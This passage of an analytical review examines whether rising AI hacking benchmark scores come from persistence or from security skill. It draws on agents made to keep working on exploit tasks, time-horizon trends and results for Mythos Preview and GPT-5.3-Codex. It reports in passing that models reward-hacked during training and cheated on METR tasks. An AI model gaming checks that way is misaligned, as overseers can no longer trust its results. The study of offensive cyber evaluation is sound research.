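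Some of the gains were in the higher tiers. On the 21 tasks where Mythos Preview had run arbitrary code, DeepSeek never got past the sandbox when it could end its own attempts, but did so in 15.9% of runs when made to continue. MiMo's rate rose from 3.2% to 19.0%. The sandbox had stopped nearly all the public models in the original test. At least these two newer models were capable of more than they showed when they could give up early.

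Since the model weights were the same, the gains come from continuing and the extra computation this involves, not from new domain skill. DeepSeek's average cost on the 21 tasks rose from $0.21 to $3.36 per run. Summarising the history may also have helped the continuing version later in the run. But only one of the 246 runs without continuation ended because the history no longer fitted, so running out of space doesn't explain why the models stopped.

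### Where continuing stops helping

The gains shrank quickly. DeepSeek added an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then it was trying to stop in 41.9% of its turns, up from 1.0%. Those turns explain only a small part of the decline, because the gain per remaining turn still fell more than 20-fold. MiMo showed the same trends, though it tried to stop less often.

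This pattern suggests that domain skill limits how much continuing can help, because more tries don't help an agent that lacks a necessary technique. Continuing also helped DeepSeek less on harder tasks. It added 2.44 capabilities (a gain of about 70%) on the 21 tasks where Mythos Preview had run arbitrary code, but only 1.20 (about 46%) on the other 20. If giving up were the main obstacle, continuing should have helped at least as much on the harder tasks, where the model had more left to achieve.

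The evidence for a skill ceiling is inconclusive, because an agent can also stall by repeating failed ideas or losing track of what it has learned. Some of the harder flaws also may not permit every capability, in which case more skill would not help.

### Goals judged impossible

In 82.9% of its runs, DeepSeek wrote in a summary that at least one capability was impossible. MiMo did so in 49.4%. After restarting from such a summary, DeepSeek worked for an average of 66 turns before trying to stop again, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109.

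Models were also less likely to achieve a capability they had judged impossible. DeepSeek later achieved it in 10.6% of cases, compared with 21.8% in runs without that judgment. The figures for MiMo were 13.7% and 28.7%.

This is only a correlation. Kang and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task and capability, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't fully explain it. But when a run is going badly, the model is more likely both to declare the goal impossible and to fail for other reasons. The comparison also counts success at any time for runs without the judgment, even before the first summary, but only success after the judgment for the others. A model that achieves a capability early is unlikely to call it impossible later, so early successes fall into the group without the judgment and widen the gap.

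Some of the judgments were certainly wrong, since in 61 cases the model went on to achieve what it had called impossible. Human experts make this mistake too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he and another specialist had dismissed one method as too complex before Mythos Preview carried it out. As with gpt-oss, giving up too early may therefore reflect a lack of expertise as well as a lack of persistence.

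### Better notes and the comparison with GPT-5.5

Kang and colleagues then changed how the agents handled their notes. When a model repeatedly tried to stop, the software made it write a summary and restart from it. The summary had to record any claim of impossibility as unproven. The table gives results for the 21 tasks where Mythos Preview had run arbitrary code. Coverage is the share of the 16 capabilities that a model achieved in at least one of three runs, averaged over the tasks.

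| | Free to stop | Made to continue | Continuing with better notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, average capabilities | 3.51 | 5.95 | 6.65 |
| MiMo, average capabilities | 4.10 | 6.38 | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek, coverage | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo, coverage | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

With the same weights and the same turn limit, both models got further when they had better notes, so missing skill can't explain the whole plateau under plain continuation. DeepSeek's runs with better notes also cost less, at $2.82 each.

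The effect of each change depended on the other. With DeepSeek, the restarts alone gave an average of 6.14 capabilities, and relabelling the claims of impossibility alone gave 5.32. Relabelling lowered the score by 0.63 when added to plain continuation but raised it by 0.51 when added to the restarts. This is the most direct test of whether premature judgments hold agents back, and the result is mixed. With only three runs per task, differences this small could be due to chance. When the agents had to summarise their history much sooner, the improved method scored slightly below plain continuation, at 5.49 against 5.68.

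MiMo's 67.0% is higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5 from the original ExploitBench results. However, GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, with reminders and no management of its history, and might have gone further under MiMo's conditions. The comparison shows that a patient attacker could get more from MiMo than a short test of GPT-5.5 would suggest, but not that MiMo is the more skilled model.

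Mythos Preview reached 91.1% coverage within 300 turns, and with reminders ran arbitrary code on 16 of the 21 tasks. With 2,000 turns and better notes, MiMo ran arbitrary code on five and DeepSeek on two. Choosing tasks where Mythos Preview had succeeded exaggerates its lead, but the number of turns clearly doesn't explain the lead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement in the very best models.

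The gains from continuing were measured on only two models and one browser engine, so it is uncertain how far they would extend to others. Like AISI's ranges, ExploitBench doesn't penalise failed attempts, so continuing would probably help less against a monitored network.

### Early stopping in ExploitGym and outside security

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a second benchmark that covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel at the core of Linux. Each task gives the agent an input that triggers a known flaw. The agent has two hours to turn this input into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a hidden string.

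Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks and spent an average of 14 minutes on each attempt, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15 and spent 67 minutes. Wang and colleagues found in the run records that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited.

Opus 4.7's low score may not reflect a general lack of persistence. Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability during training, which could have made it give up early on exploits. Stopping can also be the right decision, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. All the models together solved only 239 of the 898 tasks, even counting some longer runs, and Wang and colleagues had no working exploit for many of the rest. They also did not ask agents that stopped early to continue, so ExploitGym shows that agents stop early but not how much this lowers their scores.

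In a few runs, an agent judged a flaw useless and then searched for a different one to exploit. ExploitGym doesn't count this as solving the task, but it takes considerable persistence.

Working for longer doesn't guarantee progress either. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 solved almost no new tasks after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving more after two hours. Wang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 lacked the capacity for sustained reasoning, but it would also have plateaued if it didn't know the necessary exploit techniques.

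A joint exercise by government AI institutes found a similar difference between two openly released models on capture-the-flag tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). One model gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. The other rarely gave up, but doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes for either. Faults in the test environment may have contributed to the first model giving up, since a search for error messages found signs of faults in 40% of its failed runs, compared with 13% for the other model.

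Agents also stop early on tasks unrelated to security. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task that Qwen3.7-Max ended after four turns, having written a hypothesis but run no experiments. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a budget limit cut off 21 of 60 runs, and some agents improved substantially when allowed to continue. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its work complete early in the run.

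## Security and software progress compared across model generations

Most of the experiments so far changed one factor and kept the model fixed. Another approach is to compare how much successive models improved at hacking and at software work in general. If domain skill in security were the main cause of rising hacking scores, we would expect hacking to have improved faster than general software work. If persistence were the main cause, the two should have improved at about the same rate.

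Software work also needs domain skill, which weakens this reasoning. If companies improved security and software skills at the same pace, the two trends would match even if persistence had not changed. Clearly faster progress in security would therefore be more informative than equal progress in both.

### Estimating a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the time a person needs:

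logit *p* = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The logit of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 1.39 when *p* is 80%. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.6, the model's 50% time horizon is about 102 minutes and its 80% time horizon is about 20 minutes.

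Analysts then plot the horizons against the models' release dates and fit an exponential trend. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) per year. If *b* is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, so estimates that use different standards are still roughly comparable.

### Doubling times in the two fields

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its narrow hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period, also at the 80% standard. At these rates, time horizons grow about 5.9-fold per year in security and 7.2-fold in software.

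Other estimates for security are slightly slower. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An earlier analysis of five hacking benchmarks, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), found a doubling time of about 5 months. For software, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

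| Estimate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, AISI (80% success) | late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Security, Lyptus Research (50%) | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Software, METR's data analysed by AISI (80%) | late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Software, METR (50%) | 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Software, METR (50%) | 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

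These figures give no evidence that models' security skills have improved faster than their software skills. Since 2024, software horizons have doubled about twice as fast as the security horizons that Lyptus measured.

However, the security tests gave agents few tokens, 2.5 million in AISI's case and 2 million in Lyptus's, whereas METR checks whether each model had enough. AISI later found a 60% steeper trend with 50 million tokens. If the security trend were that much steeper, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9, shorter than the 4.2 months for software. Lyptus's horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

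METR's "software" trend is also partly a security trend, because its suite consists mainly of software, machine learning and security tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, that most of these were capture-the-flag or machine learning tasks, and that OpenAI had openly trained its coding models for such work. If so, training on security tasks could have raised the software trend as well, which would make the two trends look more alike than they are.

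Newer results don't settle the comparison. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth per year, and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. AISI appears not to have published a matching figure for security. Its estimate of 4.7 months predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both well above the trend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced a further jump in December 2026, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the announcement followed the two OpenAI models' success on the Zero Energy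 range. Success on a single range can't be converted into a growth rate.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Similar growth outside coding is some evidence for a general cause, but that cause could as easily be general knowledge or more training compute as persistence. The method doesn't work everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that on video understanding tasks METR found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it.

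### Few long tasks and few human baselines

The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to mean much. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. Leaving out any one model puts AISI's estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure.

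METR's software estimates have similar problems. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When it revised its suite and enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 months (165 days) to 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months. That change is about twice as large as the gap between the two fields.

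The tests also can't reliably measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours on this test suite unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

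Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons, since an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that would also affect the doubling time.

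Security shows the same contrast. The 2025 analysis put the best models' task horizon at 6 minutes, and Lyptus put it at about three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is a 30-fold rise in roughly eight months, but a doubling time of 5 months implies only a threefold rise. Most of the difference must come from the tasks and test conditions. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), a later note on the first analysis, acknowledges that the analysis used single-shot evaluations.

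### Tasks of the same length

Time horizons seem to favour persistence as the explanation because they measure progress by task length. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

METR's later results complicate this view. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so these tasks were near the limit of its ability. If random slips during long work were the main problem, we would expect mixed results on most of these tasks.

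Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. The standard fit, which assumes that only the time a task takes humans matters, predicts about 60%. Tasks that take humans equally long evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. A model might fail the same task every time because it lacks a skill, or because it always gives up or loses track at some point in the task.

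A doubling of a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so a model's horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it takes to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Security tasks may also be about equally hard across some other range of lengths. If so, the security and software trends could differ for a while even if models were improving equally in both fields.

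### A single rising ability

Some researchers drop human time and estimate ability directly from which tasks each model solves. The simplest method is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for school tests:

logit *p* = ability − difficulty

Each test-taker has one ability and each task has one difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose three tasks have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and ability rises by 1 with each generation of models.

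| Ability | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount in both steps, but progress seems to shift toward hard tasks. The medium task gains most in the first step, at 23 percentage points. In the second, the hard task gains 23 points and the medium task gains 15, while scores on the easy task have no room left to rise.

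This matters for persistence because longer tasks are usually harder. If scores on long tasks start to rise faster than scores on short ones, models may seem to have gained a new ability to keep going. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single rising ability could produce the same pattern in METR's data. It compared progress before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The table gives the yearly rise in success rates, in percentage points.

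| Human time | Before | After | After, as predicted by one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The single ability reproduces most of the shift, including the band with the fastest growth. Performance improved more slowly than predicted on tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, and about 8 points a year faster than predicted on tasks of over four hours. Either rising persistence or better scaffolds would produce this extra improvement on the longest tasks.

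To rule out the effect of scaffolds, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer directly, without tools or a loop. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict scores on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 beat the prediction by 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to about 25%. The 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.67 when the researchers resample the problems, but it includes zero when they resample whole model families. Without OpenAI's models, the estimate falls by about two-thirds.

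This surplus is hard to attribute to persistence, because the problems need only short reasoning. Recent models have apparently gained some skill on hard programming problems beyond their general improvement. The study does not test security skill directly, since all of its problems come from programming contests.

The Rasch model gives each AI model a single ability score, which summarizes whatever helps it succeed on the tasks. If knowledge, coding skill and persistence all improve together, the score combines them, so the Rasch model can fit well even if the gains have several causes.

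### New models arrive with new scaffolds

Testers rarely run new models on old scaffolds or old models on new ones, so if both improve at the same time, the results can't show which raised the score. Meng and colleagues found this problem throughout METR's data. When they looked for a single scaffold that covered models from before and after September 2024 on the longest tasks, only one later model remained, and it was not a reasoning model. The surplus on long tasks could therefore come from the scaffolds, the models or both.

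METR's January 2026 update provides a partial check. METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

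Switching between Vivaria and Inspect changed no model's horizon by more than about half, while the horizon grew 31-fold from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 in Vivaria and 45-fold in Inspect. The choice between these two setups therefore explains little of the progress. But METR was trying to keep its measurements consistent when it switched, so the comparison doesn't show how much a scaffold designed for a newer model can add. Meng and colleagues cite other work in which the choice of scaffold changed scores as much as the choice of model did.

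### The missing security score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) takes a broader approach, estimating one ability from many different benchmarks. It is the basis of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. According to Meng and colleagues, the analysis found that progress had sped up, mainly in fields where answers are easy to check. Security and software are both such fields, so they could have sped up together because companies find it easier to train models on checkable tasks.

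Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures:

| Model | General index | Software | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | not given |

Astra is ahead overall but behind on software, so a general score doesn't fully determine a model's score in one field. A comparable security score would show whether hacking skill follows general ability, but none appears to have been published.

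Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's task suite, which contains security tasks, is the closest thing to a common-factor analysis that includes security. They found that a single ability score per model gives almost the same picture of progress as METR's time horizons. But they assumed that one score per model was enough, and did not test whether performance on security tasks departs from it.

We need to know how much of the security score is left unexplained after accounting for general ability. Researchers could adapt Meng and colleagues' method for hard problems, with security tasks in their place:

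logit *p* = ability − difficulty + *g* × (security task) × (newer model)

They would estimate each model's ability from tasks with no security content, hold it fixed, and then estimate *g*, the extra gain of newer models on security tasks. Suppose an old model solves 27% of a set of equally difficult security tasks, and its successor's ability on other tasks is 2 logits higher. The Rasch model predicts that the successor will solve 73%. If it does, *g* is zero and general progress accounts for the whole rise. If it solves 88%, *g* is 1 logit, and something specific to security has also improved.

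METR's public data would be a reasonable starting point. Each model attempts the security and other tasks under similar conditions, so a scaffold that helps equally with both kinds of task would raise the estimate of general ability and leave *g* unchanged. A scaffold that helps more with hacking would still distort the result, as would unequal token budgets.

A value of *g* near zero wouldn't prove that persistence was responsible, because general ability includes coding skill as well as persistence. Researchers could separate the two by estimating ability twice, once from short software tasks and once from long ones. If the estimate from long tasks predicted scores on long hacking tasks much better than the estimate from short tasks, that would be evidence for persistence.

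### Parallel trends and common causes

Even if security and software horizons doubled at exactly the same rate, the two trends could have different causes. Models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so nearly any two of their abilities have risen together. Their biology knowledge rose over the same period, for example, but that isn't evidence that it makes them better at hacking. Companies also add security and software tasks to training at the same time, so a new model can improve at both for separate reasons.

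If security scores rose faster than software scores, that also wouldn't prove that domain skill was the main cause, because attacks may depend more on persistence than ordinary programming does. If one failed step ruins an attack but only delays a software project, the same improvement in recovering from errors would raise hacking scores more than programming scores.

Departures from the trend are more informative, because if persistence drives both fields, a model that is unusually good at long software tasks for its release date should also be unusually good at long hacking tasks. Including Mythos Preview, one of the models that broke AISI's security trend, shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The model's gains may have been larger in security, but a single model barely changes a trend, and METR's tasks were too short to measure the model well.

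## Claude Mythos Preview: what "not explicitly trained" establishes

Claude Mythos Preview performed far above AISI's security trend. In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

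"These capabilities" means finding unknown flaws in software and, especially, building exploits for them. Of the three causes, only autonomy resembles persistence. Reasoning and coding skill help on both long and short tasks, so even if Anthropic is right about the causes, persistence may account for only part of the jump.

In their conclusion, Carlini and colleagues credit language models' "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", their intelligence, and a thoroughness beyond any human's. The first is domain knowledge, and the last is close to persistence. Crediting domain knowledge is compatible with "not explicitly trained", because a model can learn about old bugs from ordinary training text without anyone trying to teach it hacking. The phrase describes Anthropic's intent, and the model may have learned a great deal about security anyway.

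### Results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, where it averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

The contrast with Opus 4.6 was much greater in exploit development. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. Anthropic's system card for the model describes 250 trials, so the success rate was apparently about 72%. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

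OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced similar results within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview (AISI first published 73%), a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI said that if hacking skill is a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, more jumps should follow soon.

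A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, but Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at developing exploits. Further jumps would not confirm the by-product explanation, because we would also expect them if companies were training their models harder on security.

### What the training statement leaves open

Most obviously, "not explicitly trained" doesn't rule out security text in pretraining. Anthropic describes the training data only broadly, as public web text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. This mix very probably includes descriptions of software flaws and how to exploit them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

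Carlini and colleagues therefore put more weight on flaws that nobody had reported, which the model can't have read about. It could still have known the type of bug and the usual way to exploit it. They say that the exploitation techniques were well understood, even where the flaws and the combinations were new.

Training on code could also have taught security skills. Programmers spend much of their time finding bugs, and Anthropic says that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws and exploiting them. After its security work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said its next step was to make Claude reliable at writing and reviewing patches. It has not said whether this work carried over to Mythos Preview. If it did, the model had some direct security training, and the "not explicitly trained" statement could still be accurate as long as nobody trained the model to write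 exploits.

A third possibility is that some training environments reward finding loopholes. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to pass the automatic check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Finding such a loophole resembles finding a software vulnerability, so repeated success might teach a model to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic observed some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, but there is no public evidence that it made the model better at hacking computer systems, so this explanation is conjecture.

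A sharp rise in the model's general ability at the same time supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model and found that scores had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ended. It attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but keeps the details secret. It also warns that the result depends on which benchmarks it includes, and that few of them are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. If the benchmarks include security tests, the score is not fully independent evidence of a general improvement.

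### A larger jump in exploits than in finding flaws

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single score. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests.

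Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, where Epoch AI finds a clear jump. On ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The totals were 226 and 36 when including attacks that used some other flaw.

Memory of published attacks can't explain Mythos Preview's whole lead. Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) whose flaws became known only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model.

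The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to its programme for securing important software, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

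Extensive searching also doesn't require one agent to persist for a long time. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50. That run was one of about a thousand, which together cost almost $20,000.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows the same unevenness within a single set of programs. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash they could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, a little over twice as many. But it also took full control of ten programs (grade 5), which Opus 4.6 never did.

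### Could a general cause have such uneven effects?

A purely general improvement could produce a pattern like this, because exploiting a flaw usually takes more linked steps than finding one. Suppose that finding a flaw takes one step and exploiting it takes ten, and that a new model raises the chance of success at every step from 70% to 90%. The success rate for finding flaws then rises by a factor of about 1.3, while the rate for exploiting them rises from 2.8% to 35%, a factor of 12.

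The measured gains look similar to those in the invented example. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, a factor of 1.2. On ExploitGym, the number of successes rose tenfold. In log-odds, the gains are about 0.9 on CyberGym and 2.5 on ExploitGym, compared with 1.3 and 2.9 in the example.

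The Rasch model, which uses a single ability score, predicts equal gains in log-odds across tests if all tasks within each test are equally difficult. The gap between 0.9 and 2.5 departs from that prediction but doesn't prove a separate gain in exploit skill, because the example shows that linked steps alone can produce such a gap. CyberGym may also understate progress, since Epoch AI suspects that top models are close to the benchmark's practical maximum.

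The Firefox results fit the idea of many equally difficult steps less well. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic repeated the test without them, and *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card's charts, gives these results:

| Model | At least partial control | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.6% | about 0% |
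| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.2% | 4.4% |

Mythos Preview still gained partial control in most runs, but rarely got from there to running its own code. That step was evidently much harder than the others, and success at it depended heavily on which bugs were available. The headline comparison of 181 exploits with two therefore mostly measures how well the models exploited two particular bugs.

Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs. After inspecting a few runs, Anthropic suggests that the model recognised them as the most promising but couldn't turn them into a usable attack. Without them, it explored the other bugs more deeply. If so, it could judge which bugs were worth exploiting but lacked the technique to exploit the best ones. This points to a lack of domain skill, though a more adaptable agent would also have moved on from them sooner.

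In another case, Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, with no human help after the first request. According to Carlini and colleagues, a security research company showed that the older Opus 4.6 could also exploit the flaw, but with human guidance. The guidance may have supplied technique, planning or just a reason to keep going, so we can't tell from this case which of these Opus 4.6 lacked.

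Claude Opus 4.7 also complicates a purely general explanation. Anthropic describes it as better than Opus 4.6 at advanced programming and consistent on long tasks, yet it solved fewer ExploitGym tasks. If Anthropic's attempt to reduce its hacking ability caused the lower score, general improvements don't fully determine hacking skill, which can fall while programming and long-task performance improve. But any reduction was uneven, because Opus 4.7 was also the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the 12 smart contracts.

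### GPT-5.3-Codex and direct security training

OpenAI has been more open about training for security. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published two months before Anthropic's statement, describes the model as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI's progress from that model on therefore can't all be a by-product of general training.

Earlier progress is better evidence for the by-product explanation. OpenAI had already reported increased hacking ability in GPT-5.2-Codex, the model before GPT-5.3-Codex. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI trained directly to find vulnerabilities, the earlier gains came without such training, though they may have come partly from other security training, such as capture-the-flag tasks.

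The effects of the direct training are hard to see in the results. The table combines figures from the announcement and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which includes tests by Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
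| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 53% | 80% |

The largest security gains were on attacks with many steps, and performance on general command-line tasks also rose considerably. If training in vulnerability finding had been the main cause of improvement, we would have expected a clear gain on Irregular's vulnerability tasks. Results on capture-the-flag tasks were inconsistent. OpenAI's announcement reports an increase from 67.4% to 77.6%, while the system card reports no material change on professional-level tasks when each model has twelve tries.

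OpenAI's account of the range results includes examples of both persistence and domain skill. In one scenario, the model had to control a machine through unreliable connections. The attack was fairly simple, but carrying it out took sustained coordination and a lot of guessing and checking. OpenAI regards the success as a sign of better long-term control and recovery. In a second scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

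These comparisons are rough. There are only 15 range scenarios, and a model passes one if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, but the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine. Irregular also made GPT-5.3-Codex resume when it gave up, which may have raised its scores.

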